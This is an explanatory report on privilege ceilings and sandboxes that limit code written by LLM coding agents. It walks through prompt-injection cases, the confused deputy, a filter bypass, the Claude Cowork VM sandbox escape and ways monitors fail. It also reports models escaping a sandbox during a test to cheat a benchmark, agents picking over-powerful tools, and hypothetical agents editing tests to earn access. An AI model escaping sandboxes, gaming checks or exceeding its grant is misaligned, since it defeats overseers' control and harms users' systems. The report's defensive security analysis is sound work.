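# Privilege ceilings for AI-generated code: stopping generated programs from gaining more access than they were given

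## Privileges, system calls and sandboxes for code that a model writes

A privilege ceiling is an upper limit on what a program can do to the computer it runs on and to the accounts it can reach. The limit matters most for code that a large language model writes. A coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands, may write a program and run it within the same minute, with no person in between. Most of the ideas behind privilege ceilings come from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, whose designers had to stop one user's program from damaging another user's work.

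### What one script can reach

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent may write and run a short script to reproduce the failure. Because the developer's account started the agent, the operating system gives the script the developer's permissions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes this as the usual arrangement for command-line tools run by coding agents.

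The script needs the project's source files, the test runner and somewhere to put temporary files. By default it can reach a good deal more:

- every file in the home directory that the developer can open, including other projects
- the `~/.ssh` directory, which usually holds the keys that log the developer in to other machines
- API tokens (passwords that programs use for outside services), which often sit in a file called `.env` inside the project itself
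- start-up files such as `~/.zshrc`, whose contents run whenever the developer opens a terminal, so that a change there outlives the script
- any network address that the machine can reach, for sending as well as fetching

A single access token can give an assistant far more access than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only.

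A program's authority is the set of effects that the surrounding system permits it to cause. A script's authority is *ambient* when it comes from whoever is running the script, without the script having to request it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives a compact test, which is whether naming a resource is enough to act on it. Ambient authority is convenient and mostly harmless in programs that developers write for themselves, but it becomes a problem when someone else can choose which resources the program names.

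### Users, root and the kernel

Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems attach every running program, or process, to a user account. Each file has an owner and a set of permissions that determine who may read, change or run it. One account, called root, is exempt from most permission checks. Root can read anybody's files, replace the operating system's programs and load code into its core, the kernel.

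Ordinary users sometimes need a small part of root's power. To change their own passwords, for example, they must alter a file that only root may write. Unix handles this with *setuid*, a mark on a program file that makes the program run as the file's owner instead of as the person who started it. The password-changing program works this way, and so does `sudo`, which lets approved users run commands as root. The person who starts such a program also supplies its input, so a bug in it can give root's powers to someone who should not have them. Linux later divided root's power into about forty pieces, called capabilities, so that a program could hold one (say, permission to listen on a reserved network port) without the rest. Some capabilities are much broader than others, and the one that covers mounting file systems covers so many other things that a process with it is close to being root.

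*Elevated operations* are those that need or confer special rights, such as changing user identity, mounting a file system or loading kernel code. *Privilege escalation* means obtaining an effect that the program's own grant does not permit. The script in the example could copy the developer's keys without escalating its privileges, because its grant was the developer's whole account. Becoming root would be escalation, and so would reading the keys if the script had a narrower grant that excluded them.

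The kernel, the core of the operating system, is mainly responsible for applying all of these rules. On its own, a process can only compute and rearrange its own memory. To open a file, start another program or make a network connection, it has to make a *system call*, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. A Python script and a compiled C program that open the same file make much the same call. The kernel is therefore a good place to set limits, because there are far fewer possible requests than possible programs, and the limits apply no matter who or what wrote the code.

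The kernel cannot distinguish a request to read a GitHub issue from a request to delete a repository, because both are encrypted bytes on a permitted connection. Only the remote service can tell them apart, so limits on what a program may do there have to be set in the access token.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and confinement

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is a standard source of principles for deciding how much access to give and where to check it. Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, of which three matter most here.

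*Least privilege* means that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. *Complete mediation* means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up and recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the rights may have changed since. *Fail-safe defaults* means listing what is allowed and refusing everything else. A mistake in a list of permissions is noticed quickly because somebody complains about being refused, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

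Hardly anyone achieves least privilege, even though few people dispute the principle. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories) in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. This is surely partly because the work is tedious. Somebody has to work out what each program needs and write it down, and granting too much access never produces an error message.

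*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) starts from a situation closer to that of the coding agent. A customer wants to run a stranger's program and be sure that it will not pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that confining a program is "a constraint which can be imposed on it when it runs" rather than a property of the program, so the customer does not have to understand the program first. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must run confined too. Without this rule, the script in the example could escape any limit by starting a second script.

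Lampson also showed that full confinement is hard to achieve. A program can signal to the outside through the size of its bill, or by varying the load it puts on the machine. Lampson called routes of the second kind, which were not intended for communication, covert channels. A privilege ceiling is less ambitious than full confinement. It limits the effects a program can cause but does not guarantee that data the program may read will stay where it is. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, where a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

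*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes Janus, an early system that applied these ideas to ordinary desktop software. Janus was built for the programs that web browsers launch to display downloaded files. A PostScript document, for example, is a program, and the viewers of the time ran it with all the privileges of the user's account. Janus used a Solaris debugging facility to intercept the viewer's system calls and compare them with a policy. It always allowed some calls, such as closing a file, and always refused others, including the calls for changing user identity and mounting file systems, which an unprivileged process could not have completed anyway. It allowed or refused calls such as opening a file depending on which file it was and whether the call was for reading or writing. Janus refused any call that no part of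 the policy approved. It also monitored child processes, as Lampson's rule requires.

Goldberg and colleagues reported a negligible loss of speed, and the viewers needed no changes. They called the technique *sandboxing*. An execution sandbox, in the present sense, is any environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. Current systems do much of the filtering inside the kernel.

### What changes when a model writes the program

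Janus had one large advantage because everyone knew what a document viewer was for, so a person could write the policy once and keep it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison with phone apps in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An app has a fixed purpose, a developer who declares the permissions it needs, and code that a reviewer can analyse to see whether those permissions make sense. For an agent, they write, "there is no app developer and there is no app". The user makes a request in ordinary language, which the next message may change, and the agent's programs do not exist until the request arrives. An agent asked to comment on an issue needs write access to one comment box, but it no longer needs that access if the user then asks for a summary of the same issue.

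People often do not read the code either, though it is hard to say how often. The most common safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action, and Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests. That figure does not measure how many people looked at a script before it ran, and careful users could approve as many if most requests were harmless. NVIDIA's security team nonetheless treats habituation, where users approve risky actions without reviewing them, as a real risk of relying on approval prompts. This seems right, given how many throwaway scripts an agent can produce in an afternoon.

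The larger change is that strangers can influence the code that the model writes. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *Prompt injection* uses text to make a model follow instructions that its user did not give. In the indirect form, which NVIDIA calls the primary threat to coding agents, an attacker plants the text in something the model will read while working, such as a source file, a web page or the output of a command.

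Bouras and colleagues describe how this could happen in the failing-test case. An attacker tampers with a file that the tests load, so that running them prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, along with a replacement key. An agent that believes the notice will put the attacker's key into the source code, in an edit that looks ordinary. They cite Liu and colleagues, who measured attack success rates as high as 84% against commercial coding editors. In their own trials, on five small Python repair tasks, the planted instruction took effect in 33 to 47 of 75 runs under each comparison setup that lacked separate limits for each agent. Because the researchers chose the attacks, these rates are weak evidence of how often injection happens in practice, but they do show that it works on agents doing routine jobs.

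This pattern has an older name in computer security, the *confused deputy*. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority induces to use its greater authority on their behalf. Here, the person who tampered with the test file has no rights on the developer's machine, but the agent has all of the developer's rights.

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, with some success. Christodorescu and colleagues object that this protection is only probabilistic. If a guard correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still search for the other 1%. Agents can also choose badly when no attacker is present. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases. It would therefore be unwise to let a model decide how much privilege its own code should have.

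### The generation-time ceiling

The *generator* is the model together with the software that runs it. A *generated artifact* is anything the generator writes that a machine can later run or apply, including scripts, single commands, build files, configuration files and definitions of access roles. The *privilege ceiling* is the fixed maximum authority those artifacts can have. It is set outside the generator, and nothing the code or the model does may raise it.

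"Generation-time" refers to when the limits on the code are decided, although they are enforced when it runs. In the failing-test case, the developer or the developer's organisation would decide, before the agent writes anything, that its code may read and write this one project and run the test runner, with no network or root access. If the script later tries to open the `~/.ssh` directory, the kernel blocks it, whether the line came from a planted instruction, an honest mistake or a sensible idea that nobody had anticipated.

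The timing of the grant matters because injected instructions can change what the script does. If a tool granted whatever access the finished script appeared to need, anyone who could influence the script could also influence the grant, since a malicious program can need the network just as an honest one does. Bouras and colleagues avoid this by deriving a task-wide limit from the user's request and the project's file names before the agent reads the contents of any file.

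The limit must also be stored where the generator cannot edit it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, that let it modify its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without asking. A planted instruction could therefore make Amp add commands to the list. NVIDIA recommends that agents be unable to change such files even when the user clicks to approve, and that users make any changes by hand.

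Inspecting commands before they start is also not enough. Permission to run `pytest`, a common test runner for Python, in effect allows any code in the project to run, because `pytest` loads the project's own modules. NVIDIA notes that once a command has launched another process, the agent's software can no longer monitor or control what that process does. Complete mediation therefore has to happen below the agent's software, which for local effects means in the operating system.

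A person can still grant more access. In Zhang and Zhang's *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), whose formal model is described later, only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling, but the authority in force at a given moment (the *active authority*) can shrink and grow within that ceiling. They also distinguish authority from competence (what the agent can work out) and affordance (what its tools let it attempt). If a model knows how to wipe a database and has a tool to do it, the surrounding system can still block the action.

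A ceiling guarantees that a limit on privileges will hold, while least privilege is advice about how low to set that limit. A ceiling set at the level of the developer's whole account would satisfy the definition but protect almost nothing. Even a well-chosen ceiling doesn't prevent misuse of the actions it permits. In the signing-key example, the attacker wants an edit to a source file, and editing source files is what the developer asked the agent to do.

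Most of the work on agents dates from 2026, and its vocabulary is not settled. Bouras and colleagues write "authority ceiling", and Zhang and Zhang "effect ceiling", for roughly what this report calls a privilege ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues call the most that an owner will let an agent hold its "envelope", and keep "ceiling" for combinations that an agent must never hold together, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses "initial authority envelope" for what an agent starts with. Rules declared in advance can extend that envelope during the task, so it is closer to a floor than a ceiling. *No More, No Less* (2026) uses "privilege" for the computations that a model can perform internally, not for operating-system privileges.

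"Capability" is the most easily misread of these words. On Linux it means a piece of root's power, for Saltzer and Schroeder it meant an unforgeable ticket that proves a right to one object, and in most writing about AI it means something a model can do. "Generation-time" is a descriptive label and does not seem to be a standard term.

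## Why privilege escalation is treated as the main route to compromise

Much of the research on agent security revolves around privilege escalation. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, for example, treat planted instructions, poisoned document stores and untrustworthy agents as different ways of bringing it about. Applied to generated code, the reasoning behind this emphasis has four steps:

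1. Strangers can influence what the generator writes, and no training method or filter reliably stops them.
2. Whoever sets the limits should therefore plan as if every script were hostile.
3. A hostile script inside a sound limit can cause only the effects that the limit permits.
4. Serious harm therefore needs either a limit that permits too much or a way past the limit.

Every script is treated as hostile, even though most may be harmless, because nobody can reliably pick out the bad ones in advance. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes the case of PandasAI, a library that turns a question about data into Python code and runs it. PandasAI filtered the code for dangerous operations first, but NVIDIA's testers got around the filter through other libraries that the approved ones had loaded. An outside researcher had publicly reported a problem in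 April 2023. The maintainers released initial fixes in July 2024, and by November NVIDIA had a demonstration that got past them. NVIDIA concluded that filters are worth having as an extra layer, but that only isolation can contain generated code. This seems right, because a filter can miss dangerous operations that its developers did not foresee, while isolation limits code to the access it was given.

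Code can also be dangerous without an attacker. Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate only when malicious input prompts them to. This simplifies their model but is too optimistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during a security test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Hacker News describes this as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark.

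The last step of the argument is nearly a tautology, because any harm must come from effects either inside the limit or outside it. The argument doesn't establish which is more common. It also relies on the unstated assumption that somebody can set a limit that allows the task but prevents serious harm. That is fairly easy for a script that only runs tests, but much harder for one that has to change live customer records.

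### Higher accounts, other users and confused deputies

Ji and colleagues borrow their categories from older systems such as Unix and Android. In *vertical* escalation, a program with an ordinary account gains the privileges of a higher one, usually root. In *horizontal* escalation, it gains access to the resources of another user with the same level of privilege. If the failing-test script ran on a shared build server, becoming root there would be vertical escalation, and reading another customer's source code would be horizontal. Bugs in programs or the kernel can lead to both, and a program that becomes root can usually read every user's files too.

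A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its own access for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to write debugging output to the system's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues quote Hardy's diagnosis in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), that such a program serves two masters and "has no way to keep them apart". For a coding agent, they write, the masters are the person who installed it and whatever file or tool description it last retrieved.

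Hardy's remedy was for the caller to give the deputy an unforgeable ticket for the file instead of just its name, so that the deputy would act with the caller's rights and not its own. A language model probably could not apply this remedy unaided, because it receives the developer's request and the stranger's text in the same stream.

Ji and colleagues also describe *collusion*, in which two programs combine permissions that neither could misuse alone. In their example, one phone app can read email credentials and another has internet access. Hegelich and colleagues point out that two coding agents with different permissions could do the same through a file in a shared project folder.

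The confused deputy fits awkwardly into the usual definition of escalation. If escalation means obtaining an effect that the program's own grant does not permit, Hardy's compiler did not escalate. The user gained something, but the compiler did only what it was allowed to do, so it would not have exceeded a limit on its privileges. Ji and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a wider definition, which counts as escalation any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, including a message from one agent to another. They acknowledge that often nobody knows this set in advance. Their definition also makes it true almost automatically that escalation is the main route to compromise, because nearly every harmful action is one that the task did not need, so the claim is useful to a defender only under the narrower definition.

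### The Claude Cowork disclosure

Escalation and an overly broad limit can combine to cause damage. In July 2026 the security firm Accomplish AI disclosed a way to escape the sandbox in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. The Hacker News reported that the Mac version of Cowork ran the agent's work inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer (the *guest*) with its own kernel, running on the real one (the *host*). Users connected the folders they wanted the agent to work on, but the software shared the Mac's entire disk with the guest, with read and write access, and relied on the guest's own permissions to hide it. Only root inside the guest could see the whole disk, and the agent had an unprivileged account.

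The guest virtual machine's kernel had a recently disclosed flaw that let an ordinary account become root. Accomplish AI's researchers connected one folder and sent one short message, and the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt.

Becoming root in the virtual machine mattered here because of the shared disk, although a virtual machine is supposed to contain even a program that has root. On the Mac, the agent had the rights of the logged-in user, which were enough to reach SSH keys and cloud credentials. In terms of the four-step argument, the user had chosen a limit of one folder, but the real limit was the user's whole account, because a single kernel flaw was enough to get from one to the other.

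According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a fix. The same article elsewhere says the flaw was patched, which appears to contradict this. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who run it locally are still exposed. Accomplish AI put the number of affected Mac users at about 500,000.

The firm's advice included closing off the route to the kernel flaw, but more interestingly, it recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the wider share read-only. Its researcher Oren Yomtov argued that flaws of this type appear so regularly that defenders are "structurally one bug behind, all the time". If he is right, it makes sense to assume that code will sometimes become root in the guest and to ensure that it gains little by doing so.

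Containers have a similar weakness. Unlike a virtual machine, a container uses the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can be enough for an escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes. Even without such a flaw, carelessly sharing host files with a container can undo the isolation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examines the security of software released with research papers, describes a container that ran a web crawler as root because its build file never named another user. Running as root is a mild fault in most containers, but this one visited web pages controlled by strangers and had write access to host files, so a browser bug could have given an attacker access to the host.

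### Where threat lists put escalation

Threat lists give limited support to the claim that privilege escalation is the main route to compromise. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of the security of AI-assisted programming and identified 21 threats in nine classes. These include the confused deputy combined with excessive privilege, poorly isolated execution, and generated configuration files that lack essential security controls. The paper organizes the threats by the structure of the system rather than by frequency or damage, so its list is not evidence that escalation comes first.

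Jha and colleagues identify the shift from proposing edits to running commands as the point where the danger changes. A flaw in a proposed edit stays there until somebody accepts it, but once the agent runs commands, a flaw can immediately affect the developer's machine or a build server.

Hegelich and colleagues link their list of threats to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. In their sequence of attack stages, privilege escalation comes after the initial exploitation and before the attacker steals data or arranges to stay on the machine. This is probably the more useful way to think about escalation. Attackers escalate to reach something they cannot yet reach, and they can skip the stage if they already have the access they need.

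### How often models write over-privileged code

Models also write access policies, cloud templates and container definitions, so a model may have written the limit that permits too much. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that models often get these files wrong, although few measure excess privilege separately from other faults.

The most direct figures come from *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which tested a model that translated written rules into Rego, a language for access policies, in a single attempt. When the rule was meant to forbid something, 62.5% of the policies were wrong, for example because they contained no active rule against the action. When a rule depended on who owned a record, 60% of the policies left out that condition, as did 44% when the rule depended on the record's status. One kind of mistake turned permission for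 "the assigned nurse" into permission for every nurse. Policies with these mistakes can still compile without errors. The rates come from the simple baseline in a paper that proposes a better method, so they probably show models at their least supervised.

The evidence on policies for cloud accounts is thinner. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which model-written policies for Amazon's cloud tended to be too permissive, largely because the requests were vague. The summary does not include how often this happened.

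In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) asked seven models to write files in Terraform, a language for describing cloud resources. Each model produced 510 files across 17 tasks. When the prompt did not mention security, only one file in the comparison passed every check by a scanner called Checkov. When the prompt named the checks, Claude Opus 4 passed 23.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 1.4%. These results don't measure how often the models grant too much access, because the tasks covered storage, encryption keys and networks, not access roles, and a file could fail for a missing log or unencrypted disk.

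All-or-nothing scoring also lowers the pass rate. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), only 8.4% of generated templates passed every applicable check, although 75.3% of the individual checks on those same templates passed. The lower figure matters because an attacker may need only one mistake, but that mistake has to grant access.

Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, count "admin by default" as one of nine faults in scripts that set up servers. They gave 89 requests designed to invite insecure answers to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only 7% of the resulting scripts were secure. An explicit instruction to write secure code raised this to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use today because of how the requests were designed and because both models are now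 old.

Firouzi and colleagues also asked the models to find faults in existing snippets. Step-by-step instructions raised GPT-4o's overall detection rate from 80% to 88%, but its rate for unnecessary administrator rights in scripts for Ansible, a server-configuration tool, fell from 62.5% to 43.8%. There were only 16 such snippets, so the drop could be noise, but relying on a model's review to catch this fault would still be unwise.

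Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, following instructions in files called manifests. Jha and colleagues report that generated manifests and container files often copy habits from public repositories, such as running as root, enabling kernel capabilities that the program does not need and using default accounts with too much access, but they give no rate for any of these habits. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) analysed 2,662 problems that developers had reported on Stack Overflow, and tested models at repairing such faults, not at writing the files from scratch. Its best method combined a model with fixed format checks and made 98.5% of corrections successfully. Jha and colleagues also cite work in which a model fixed the faults a scanner had found but opened new escalation paths that the scanner's rules did not cover.

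People write over-privileged code as well. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measured excess permissions in developers' policies for serverless applications, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. It notes that a policy can become too broad without anyone editing it, when the provider splits an old permission into finer ones. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026) compared models with human authors directly. All 16 models produced Ansible code with security weaknesses and did consistently worse than the humans, though again the weaknesses were of many kinds. So there is good evidence that models grant too much access, but rather little evidence that they grant more than people do.

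### What agents choose when nobody attacks them

Agents also choose tools that give them more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which Parkinson and colleagues cite, tested this by offering three powerful tools and three less powerful ones in each scenario. Any of the six could do the task. The rate at which models needlessly used a powerful tool ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

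The researchers also made the modest tools fail temporarily with errors unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The test used simulated tools, not scripts, but coding agents often encounter errors, and it seems likely that some would respond by asking for administrator rights.

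Better models may not solve this by themselves. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a test of ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that found substantial over-privilege, with more errors when requests were incomplete. When Tu and Tu trained a small model to stay within the authority each task needed, the share of test runs in which it exceeded that authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Both the trained and untrained models received the same written instruction to use the least privilege. The published result comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run completed tasks safely 98% of the time, compared with about 86% for the other two. Tu and Tu present the method as a supplement to permission checks and sandboxes.

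### The figure of 322%

*4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025), a post by the security company Apiiro, claims that "privilege escalation paths jumped 322%" with AI coding assistants. Apiiro analysed a large sample, covering tens of thousands of code repositories and several thousand developers at Fortune 50 companies. But the post does not define an escalation path, give the number of paths before and after, or state what the increase is relative to. IT Brew (2025) read the figure as a comparison between AI-assisted code and code written in the standard way. That is a natural reading, but another figure in Apiiro's post compares June 2025 with December 2024, so the 322% may instead be a change over time.

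The significance of the 322% increase depends heavily on its baseline. The increase means about 4.2 times as many escalation paths. Apiiro also reports that developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as their colleagues, and that their teams had ten times as many security findings. If all three figures share a baseline, the number of escalation paths per commit rose by somewhere between 5% and 40%, and escalation paths became a smaller share of all findings. The post does not establish that they do, so this calculation only illustrates how little can be concluded from the 322% figure alone.

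Outsiders cannot easily check the figure either. A separate Apiiro report, *Faster code, greater risks*, describes the company's data as proprietary, and Apiiro sells a product that the post recommends as the remedy. Apiiro's examples, such as broken login flows, are weaknesses in finished applications that outsiders might later exploit, and they have little to do with whether a script can get out of its sandbox. The figure is reasonable evidence that one company's scanner flagged more such weaknesses as AI-assisted coding spread, but I would not use it to support any broader claim.

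### Harm without escalation

A script can steal or destroy a great deal without escalating its privileges, which is an objection to treating escalation as the main route to compromise. Hegelich and colleagues describe coding agents as a natural setting for *living off the land*, where an attacker uses the ordinary programs already on a machine instead of bringing malicious ones. These programs include the shell, the file search and the download tool, all of which the agent is supposed to use.

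According to a press report, a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent to the Pentagon's unclassified network in 2026. The agent ran for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. It had administrator credentials from the start, so nothing it reportedly did required privilege escalation. Sandboxes are also of limited use here. Jha and colleagues point out that a sandbox can protect the host machine while the agent misuses a remote service through valid credentials.

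The Pentagon case is an example of a limit that permitted too much, which the four-step argument already covers, and a narrower grant would have prevented most of the damage. That explanation does not cover the signing-key attack, in which the harmful edit needed only the permission that the honest task required.

A sequence of permitted steps can have the same effect as privilege escalation. Hegelich and colleagues tested an idealised policy that specified what each task allowed but checked every action separately. It missed 4 of 12 multi-stage attacks because the steps stayed within the task's scope. The sample is small, and the researchers built the test to show the value of their own system, which tracks where data came from. Still, the result is unsurprising, since a list of permitted actions does not record their combined effect.

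Whether privilege escalation is the main route to compromise depends on what access the program already has. For an agent that runs under a developer's full account, which is still a common arrangement, it probably isn't. Such an agent can already read the keys, change the code and use the network, so an attacker would gain little by becoming root. Escalation becomes the main route when the privilege ceiling is low, as it is for a script that can reach only a disposable copy of one project, with no network and no credentials. Everything worth stealing is then beyond the ceiling, so an attacker has to find a way past it, and flaws in enforcement matter most.

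## The ceiling as a fixed upper bound

A low ceiling is only useful if it stays low while the agent works, and agents change a good deal during a long task. They load new tools, save notes that shape their later behaviour, start other agents, and move from testing code to publishing it. Any of these changes can lead to requests for more access, honest or not. Zhang and Zhang designed their model for this situation. It lets an agent's access grow and shrink during a task, but only under a limit that stays fixed however much the agent changes.

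### The clamp

In the model, a user starts a task by issuing a *grant*. The grant fixes the ceiling C, which is a set of permitted effects, and a smaller set of permissions that are active at the start. As the task proceeds, the agent's software proposes new sets of active permissions. A monitor, which is a program outside the agent's control that checks every action, turns each proposal into the active authority P with one formula:

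P = proposed ∩ C

The symbol ∩ stands for whatever two sets have in common, so the formula drops any proposed permission that is outside C. (Permission boundaries in cloud accounts, which a later section covers, work in a similar way.)

An agent can give up permissions at any time. Any other proposed change needs evidence of a kind that the grant names in advance, such as a test result. Swapping one permission for another also needs evidence, because a swap adds a permission. Evidence can change which part of the ceiling C is active, but only a new grant from the user can change C itself.

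Suppose the ceiling for the failing-test job contains four permissions: reading the project, running tests, editing source files and fetching packages. It leaves out pushing code to the shared repository and reading the `~/.ssh` directory.

| Event | Proposed | Active authority P |
|---|---|---|
| The user issues the grant | | read, test |
| The agent reproduces the failure, which the grant accepts as evidence for editing | read, test, edit | read, test, edit |
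| A planted instruction makes the agent propose pushing code, with forged evidence | read, test, edit, push | read, test, edit |
| The agent finishes the repair and gives up editing | read, test | read, test |

The forged evidence in the third row achieves nothing, because the monitor applies the formula however good the evidence looks.

A grant also contains a *transition envelope*, a list of the kinds of change under which the grant stays valid. If a change is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if every active permission is still below the ceiling. For example, switching the agent to another company's model might leave its permissions unchanged, but it would no longer be the agent the user approved. A change in the task also counts, such as moving from testing code to pushing it, which involves a more serious effect even if the model and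 tools stay the same.

The envelope permits or blocks changes by kind, so a series of harmless-looking changes can get through. For example, a permitted new dependency and a permitted settings edit might together open a route to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this *compositional drift* and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open.

### Evidence that the agent can produce itself

Much practical advice on managing agents recommends *earned autonomy*, in which an agent with a good record gets more access. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling, but they do not let a good record raise the ceiling. The record can be unreliable because the agent often produces it. In the example, the agent can edit source files, probably including the tests. If passing tests earned it the right to push code, a hijacked agent could edit the tests until they passed.

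If evidence of this kind could raise C, an agent could raise its own ceiling repeatedly, and the only guaranteed limit would be the highest ceiling it could reach through its conduct. For example, a hijacked agent can behave well for twenty runs, so a rule that unlocks the production database after twenty clean runs is almost as insecure as granting access on the first day.

Faked evidence matters less below the ceiling because, at worst, P grows until it equals C, which the user accepted at the start. An owner can therefore base the evidence rule on error rates or test results, even though these would be far too weak to serve as a security boundary.

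If the agent can produce all the evidence it needs, approving C is as dangerous against an attacker as activating all of it, however small P is. A small P still reduces the damage from honest mistakes. A guarantee lower than C requires some permission to depend on something the session cannot produce, such as a person's signature or a test that somebody else runs. In the example, fetching packages could require the developer's signature. The session would then be guaranteed to do no more than read, test and edit until the developer signed.

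In principle, a designer could calculate how much access an evidence rule lets an agent gain. The designer would start with the initial permissions, add every permission that an agent holding them could find evidence for, and repeat until nothing new appears. But nobody can do this exactly, because it requires predicting everything a shell command might do. The ceiling is a cruder limit, but the user knows it in advance.

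Active authority also tends to grow, since evidence accumulates and nothing forces an agent to give up permissions. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any permission that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces the agent's typical exposure but doesn't lower the guaranteed upper bound, because the same kind of evidence can restore a dropped permission.

### Why effects stay below the ceiling

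Zhang and Zhang call their main result *non-amplification*. It means that no change to an agent can produce protected effects beyond the ceilings that the user issued. Protected effects are the ones that the system guards, such as file changes and network traffic. For an action a, let Eff(a) be the protected effects that it actually has, and Req(a) the effects that the monitor has on record as its request. The core of the proof is a single chain, in which ⊆ means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left:

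Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ C

- Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) is an assumption. It means that requests never understate what an action will do.
- Req(a) ⊆ P holds because the monitor refuses any action whose request goes beyond the active authority.
- P ⊆ C follows from the clamp, since the common part of two sets cannot contain anything that is missing from either.

This covers one action that the monitor has allowed. If every protected effect comes from such an action, then every protected effect is inside C. For a child agent, P(child) ⊆ P(parent) ⊆ C, and the same reasoning applies to grandchildren and beyond as long as the line of delegation is finite. The bound holds regardless of how long the run lasts or how many changes occur during it. If the user issues several grants, every effect is inside the ceiling of at least one grant.

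The result rests on four assumptions:

1. *Complete mediation*: no protected effect happens without the monitor's approval.
2. *Sound requests*: an action never does more than its request covers.
3. *Contained delegation*: whatever authority an agent passes on stays inside a ceiling that the user issued.
4. *Monitor integrity*: the agent cannot alter the monitor or its records.

The proof is easy once these are in place, so nearly all of the practical difficulty is in making them true.

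### How the guarantee fails

If mediation is incomplete, effects can occur without being checked against P. For example, the monitor might approve "run tests" but not detect the network connection that one of the tests opens. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an audit of the open-source coding agent OpenCode, contains what looks like a milder case. OpenCode's planning mode refuses edits through the built-in editing tool but allows shell commands, which can usually edit files too. Unless something else restricts the shell, the refusal blocks only one way of editing files.

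Requests can also be unsound even when the monitor checks every action. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the agent's software reloads its settings and gains a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests, whose output now goes to an outside server. The request describes only a local test run, so the monitor approves it, correctly applying its rule to outdated information. Each further run sends more data, with no limit on the number of runs.

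No monitor can determine exactly what an arbitrary program will do, so a sound request has to overestimate it. For a generated script, the simplest safe overestimate is probably everything its sandbox allows. The monitor then needs the sandbox's configuration but does not have to analyze the script.

Delegation fails when a child gets authority from somewhere other than its parent's grant. For example, a parent that only has permission to read the project might start a child that inherits the developer's login and all its keys. The operating system is unlikely to block this. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent handing work to a more powerful agent looks to the operating system like ordinary communication between two programs.

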